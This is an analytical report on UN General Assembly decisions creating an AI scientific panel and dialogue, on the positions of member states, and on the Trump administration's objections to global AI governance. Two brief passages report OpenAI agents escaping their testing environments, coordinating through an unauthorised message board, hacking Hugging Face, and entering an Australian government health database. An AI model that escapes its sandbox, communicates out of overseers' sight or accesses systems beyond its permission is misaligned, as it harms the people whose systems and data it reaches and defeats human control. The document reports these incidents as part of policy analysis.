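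The United States called paragraph 8 unnecessary, but it joined the consensus on the paragraph and did not disassociate itself from it. It can therefore take part in the 2027 consultations and try to keep them from producing much, or stay away and cite its statement.

The United States reserved formal disassociation for two other matters. One was the references to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) in paragraph 4. The delegate said that the resolution "reaffirms" the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, the UN plan that contains the goals. The delegate called the plan "soft global governance", incompatible with American sovereignty and harmful to Americans' rights and interests, and said the United States would no longer reaffirm the goals "as a matter of course".

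Paragraph 4 is milder than the delegate suggested. It describes the Dialogue as a place for discussion "with a view to enabling" AI to contribute to the goals, and it does not oblige any state to pursue them. But that contribution is part of the Dialogue's stated purpose, so the United States accepted the meetings while rejecting one of the reasons for holding them. Its own resolution had promoted using AI to advance the same goals 17 months earlier.

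The other disassociation was from the references to gender in paragraphs 1 and 3, which call for gender balance among the Panel's leaders and members. The delegate wanted "more precise language" about women and their meaningful participation. Rahimi-Midani took these words as support for women's participation, which they are, but he does not mention that the United States disassociated itself from the only provisions in the resolution that ask for women to have a fair share of seats.

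The delegate did not object to the rest of the text, including the passages on human rights, human oversight and open-source models. American diplomats had expressed reservations about technology transfer in response to both the US resolution and the Compact, but the delegate expressed none here. The United States had less need to, because resolution 79/325 does not mention technology transfer. The resolution does mention helping developing countries build capacity in high-performance computing, and the United States did not object to that.

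### Other governments on the same text

Argentina went further than the United States and disassociated itself from the entire resolution. It said the text did not reflect its priorities and recalled that it had already done the same with the Pact for the Future and its annexes. Rahimi-Midani overlooked Argentina's disassociation when he wrote that all 193 members had reached consensus on how to govern AI.

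Russia, which had dissociated itself from the Compact in 2024, moved in the opposite direction. It welcomed the two bodies and wanted the UN to play a key role in AI governance. It stressed that the bodies must stay out of military matters, and it criticised "illegitimate unilateral measures" that hold back technological development, presumably meaning Western sanctions and export controls.

Britain supported the Panel but regretted that the Assembly was adopting the resolution without knowing its full cost. Its delegate also said that the limit of two members per nationality existed only to keep the Panel geographically balanced, and that it did not reserve seats for any country or let governments designate members.

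The EU admitted the process had been "tougher than expected" and that it was "not entirely satisfied", without saying why. It had cared most about the Panel's scientific independence and keeping the Dialogue open to companies, researchers and civil society. The American delegate did not mention companies or civil society.

Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, joined the consensus but warned others not to mistake the group's flexibility for a willingness to give up its core priorities. The group had wanted a clear outcome from the Dialogue, strong provisions on capacity-building and a real part in nominations. Iran said more bluntly that member states must keep firm control over who sits on the Panel, and that the final text had largely disregarded the G77's demands. Paragraph 8 went further than the United States thought necessary, but not as far as Iran had asked.

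China endorsed Iraq's statement and said that it had consistently supported "a leading role" for the UN in global AI governance. Its delegate welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue, and also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Chinese government had proposed in July at a conference in China. Rahimi-Midani thought it was too early to tell whether such a body would complement the UN's work or compete with it.

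## Why did the Trump administration reject global AI governance, and do its reasons hold up?

Six months after the United States let the General Assembly create the Panel and the Dialogue, it voted against appointing the Panel's members and called both bodies an overreach. The Trump administration argued that regulation by international bodies slows innovation, that authoritarian states influence those bodies, that AI policy belongs to sovereign states, and that AI lies outside the UN's core missions. These would be serious objections to a UN regulator, but they are much weaker against a panel that summarises research and a meeting that lasts two days a year. They carry more weight if the two bodies are steps toward a regulator, as the administration later warned.

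### From the Paris summit to the vote on the Panel

In February 2025 the United States declined to sign a non-binding declaration at the AI summit in Paris. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, American officials had not explicitly rejected global governance at that point.

The administration made a broader complaint in its July AI Action Plan. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes the main passage. The administration supported cooperation among like-minded nations, but said that too many such efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". It also said that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The administration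 was objecting to what many international efforts contained, and its complaint did not rule out better ones.

Trump also saw a possible role for the UN. On 23 September he told the General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI verification system to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, and added, "Hopefully, the U.N. can play a constructive role." The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI by international bodies. The two speeches are compatible, since Trump wanted to use AI to enforce an existing treaty, while Kratsios was rejecting international rules for AI itself.

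The State Department sounded milder than Kratsios. A spokesperson said the United States would "vigorously advocate" in such bodies for AI governance that favoured innovation, matched American values and countered authoritarian influence, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. But the United States was absent when the UN launched the Dialogue on 25 September, although Microsoft and Meta both spoke.

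On 27 October the administration raised its objection in the First Committee, where the General Assembly discusses disarmament. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) calls efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and cites the president's policy as the reason.

The Assembly appointed the Panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not record a vote. Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined a European Union statement welcoming the Panel, so the United States failed to persuade some of its closest partners. In the UN's summary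 of the meeting, the American representative does not criticise any of the 40 candidates or the way the Secretary-General chose them.

### Regulation and innovation

At the Security Council, Kratsios repeated the August warning that overregulation stifles innovation, and said that it also makes people more likely to use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He described "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. His dismissal of these risks supports his warning about overregulation, because international rules would have drawbacks and few benefits if AI posed no large-scale danger.

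Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can regulate anything. The Panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, covers subjects from AI's capabilities to its effects on jobs and children, but makes no policy recommendations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), reports that the co-chairs deliberately left recommendations out because they thought including them would politicise the evidence. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had earlier told NBC News that it was "a misrepresentation" to say the UN was getting into the regulation of AI.

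The administration's best reply is that non-binding texts can still change what governments do. Chatham House hoped the two bodies would produce non-binding norms, which it said "can still be powerful". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for developing countries, describes the Panel as a possible shared source of evidence for policymakers. If a country with a large market cites the Panel when it writes an AI law, American companies will have to comply to do business there.

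Many governments also want more than discussion. Panama's foreign minister urgently called for an international regulatory framework at the same Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke. A year later, Guterres proposed a multilateral system with independent oversight for managing AI risks (Jeong, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*). The administration is therefore right that some supporters of the Panel and the Dialogue eventually want binding rules. But the United States could oppose those rules when someone proposed them. Without the Panel, governments would still regulate AI, perhaps with worse evidence.

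International talks could lower the cost of regulation for American companies. Axios (2025) noted that companies that operate internationally face different rules and compliance costs, and one of the Dialogue's goals is to make national rules more compatible.

Kratsios's dismissal of extreme risks has been harder to defend since July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel described the incident in a brief that September, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The incident was the kind of loss of control that people who worry about extreme risks had warned about, though it did not threaten human survival.

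The administration had already begun to take dangerous models more seriously at home. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, so it fits his opposition to regulation, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that worrying about severe risks hinders progress.

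Some leading American developers also want international standards. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Security Council in September 2026 for common standards for measuring frontier AI's capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed systems that would let states evaluate frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Their support shows that two of the companies with the most to lose from bad rules do not regard all international coordination as a threat. It does not prove that the standards would be harmless to innovation, because large companies can meet them more easily than small rivals can.

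### Authoritarian influence

The administration has better evidence that authoritarian states try to shape the UN's work on AI. According to Chatham House, China worked with developing countries during the negotiations on the Compact to promote state-centred governance, strict sovereignty and non-interference. CSIS observed that many governments claimed a right to shape the Panel, which raised questions about how non-democratic states might use it. In February 2026, Ukraine abstained over an expert whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said the expert managed a leading Russian state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest.

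One compromised expert could weaken a passage of a report but would struggle to control a panel of 40, which limits the number of members of any one nationality, including Chinese members. The Action Plan's example doesn't apply well, because neither the Panel nor the Dialogue writes technical standards for facial recognition. The Dialogue is more exposed to political pressure, because governments represent themselves there and will hold consultations on common understandings in 2027.

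Even if the concern is justified, staying away is not obviously the right response for the United States. The Action Plan lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies as a policy action, which is hard to do from outside them. CSIS argued that the American rejection widened a leadership gap that China appeared ready to fill, and that Kratsios seemed to want to minimise these bodies' role instead of leading them.

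The administration could answer that American participation would make the UN bodies more legitimate while developing countries and China outvoted it anyway. This argument has some force because each state has one vote in the General Assembly. But China is also building an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to establish in July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. The United States has much more influence at the UN than it would have in that organization, so a weak UN process may not serve its aim of limiting Chinese influence.

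### Sovereignty

Kratsios said that a flourishing future with AI would come through "the independence and sovereignty of nations", not "bureaucratic management". The October statement to the First Committee likewise says that AI governance must respect national sovereignty.

Gill, the UN's technology envoy, agreed with much of this, saying that regulation "stays where regulation can be done in sovereign jurisdictions". Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council in September 2026 that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, as Shang and Tan (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. The United States therefore shares its commitment to sovereignty with governments that want the UN to do more.

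The administration might mean that even non-binding pressure interferes with a country's choices, but it puts the same kind of pressure on others. American officials have warned the European Union against regulating AI further, and in April 2026 Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told an audience in Brussels that Europe's rules were driving American companies away. This advice does not violate European sovereignty because the EU can ignore it, just as the United States can ignore a report from the Panel.

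National control also leaves a gap when one country's AI causes harm in another. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister revealed on the day of the September 2026 Security Council meeting that one of OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government database of health statistics. Australia can prosecute or fine a company that breaks its laws, but it does not control how the United States supervises tests on American soil. Spain's representative had said in February that AI required frameworks "that no State can build by itself". He did not show that the UN is the best place to build them, and a treaty between two countries might sometimes work faster. But the countries most exposed to harm from abroad may have little to offer in return for one.

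### The UN's core missions

When the United States asked for the February vote, its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.

This list leaves out development, although the UN Charter names cooperation on economic and social problems as one of the organisation's purposes. AI also affects the missions on the list. The Dialogue covers human rights, and France argued in September 2026 that frontier AI was a matter for the Security Council because it gives more people access to dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry. Trump's proposal to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention rests on a similar link between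 AI and security.

The administration did not apply its objection consistently to other technologies. In the October statement where it called UN control of AI counterproductive, it also said UN members should continue promoting a secure cyberspace through the First Committee.

Doubting the UN's competence to deal with AI is more reasonable than denying that AI falls within its remit. Chatham House doubted that UN institutions could keep pace with the technology or respond to a sudden crisis, and pointed to their shortage of money, which American funding cuts had made worse. The Panel has worked faster than this suggests. It produced its preliminary report less than five months after its appointment, and described the Hugging Face incident about two months after it happened. But summarising evidence quickly is much easier than managing an emergency, and nobody has tested whether the UN can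 manage one.

The United States made a stronger case in its confidential paper of April 2024, where it asked, before any new bodies were added, what existing UN agencies could not do. The Trump administration did not address that question when it claimed overreach.

### What the administration offered instead

The administration wants other countries to adopt American AI and American standards, which CSIS describes as the aim of a July 2025 executive order on AI exports. The idea is that technology can spread rules without a treaty. A ministry that runs its services on American models and data centres would probably also adopt the security practices and technical formats built around them. Kratsios told the Security Council that partners could build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure.

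At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States also made its offer more concrete there, with three programmes described in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Commerce Department would include partner countries' own AI companies in American export packages. A new branch of the Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, would help governments use AI in public services. The Treasury was launching a World Bank fund to help countries overcome barriers to adopting AI.

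The World Bank is an international body too, but votes there depend largely on shareholdings, and the United States is the largest shareholder. The choice suggests that the administration objects less to international institutions when it has more control over them.

The State Department also leads Pax Silica, a group formed in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its second summit in June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues, and the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement there supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Helberg called the American alternative "innovation sovereignty", which he defines in IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs rather than control every layer of a supply chain at home.

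For a developing country, this offer may be worth more in the short term than the Panel or the Dialogue, since neither has computing power or money to hand out. But a country has less say as a customer than as a participant, and the supplier can change its terms. Governments can do both. Costa Rica, which had helped lead the negotiations on the Panel and the Dialogue, joined Pax Silica in June. So did El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the first Dialogue a few days later.

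### The American position in 2026

As of December 2026, the United States rejects any UN authority over AI, but it attends some UN meetings on the subject and is open to narrower cooperation.

Helberg described this opening on 1 June at an event held by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries against cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He added that the administration had not yet decided how to proceed.

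The United States attended the first full meeting of the Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Tanner and colleagues, it sent a working-level delegation, and Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Attending was a modest change from September 2025, when the United States stayed away from the launch, and it gave the administration a chance to promote its own approach in a body it had called an overreach.

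Trump was harsher at the General Assembly on 22 September. He said the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Reports of his 2025 speech mentioned a constructive role for the UN on AI, but reports of this one do not.

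The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This is a more careful argument than the claim that the Panel and the Dialogue already regulate AI, because Kratsios accepted that governments may talk and was concerned with what they might later agree to. He also said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, although Altman had told the same meeting that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe.

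Around the same time, the United States and China reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. The deal fits Helberg's idea of cooperating on specific harms and shows that the administration will make agreements with a rival when it can limit their scope. Rozen and Whittington report that Kratsios also addressed a G20 gathering at which China signed a set of principles. Reporters did not receive the text, so it is unclear what China agreed to.

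In late November Russia brought a draft on AI governance to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussing civilian AI for development and addresses support for the Panel and the Dialogue. The committee approved it 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The European Union also objected. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its concerns were mainly procedural.

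The committee's approval is only a recommendation to the full Assembly, and the United States was again on the losing side. But far more countries joined it than in February, when it attacked the Panel itself and only Paraguay voted with it. Many US allies will resist a text they consider badly designed or premature, even though they support the bodies the administration wants to restrain.
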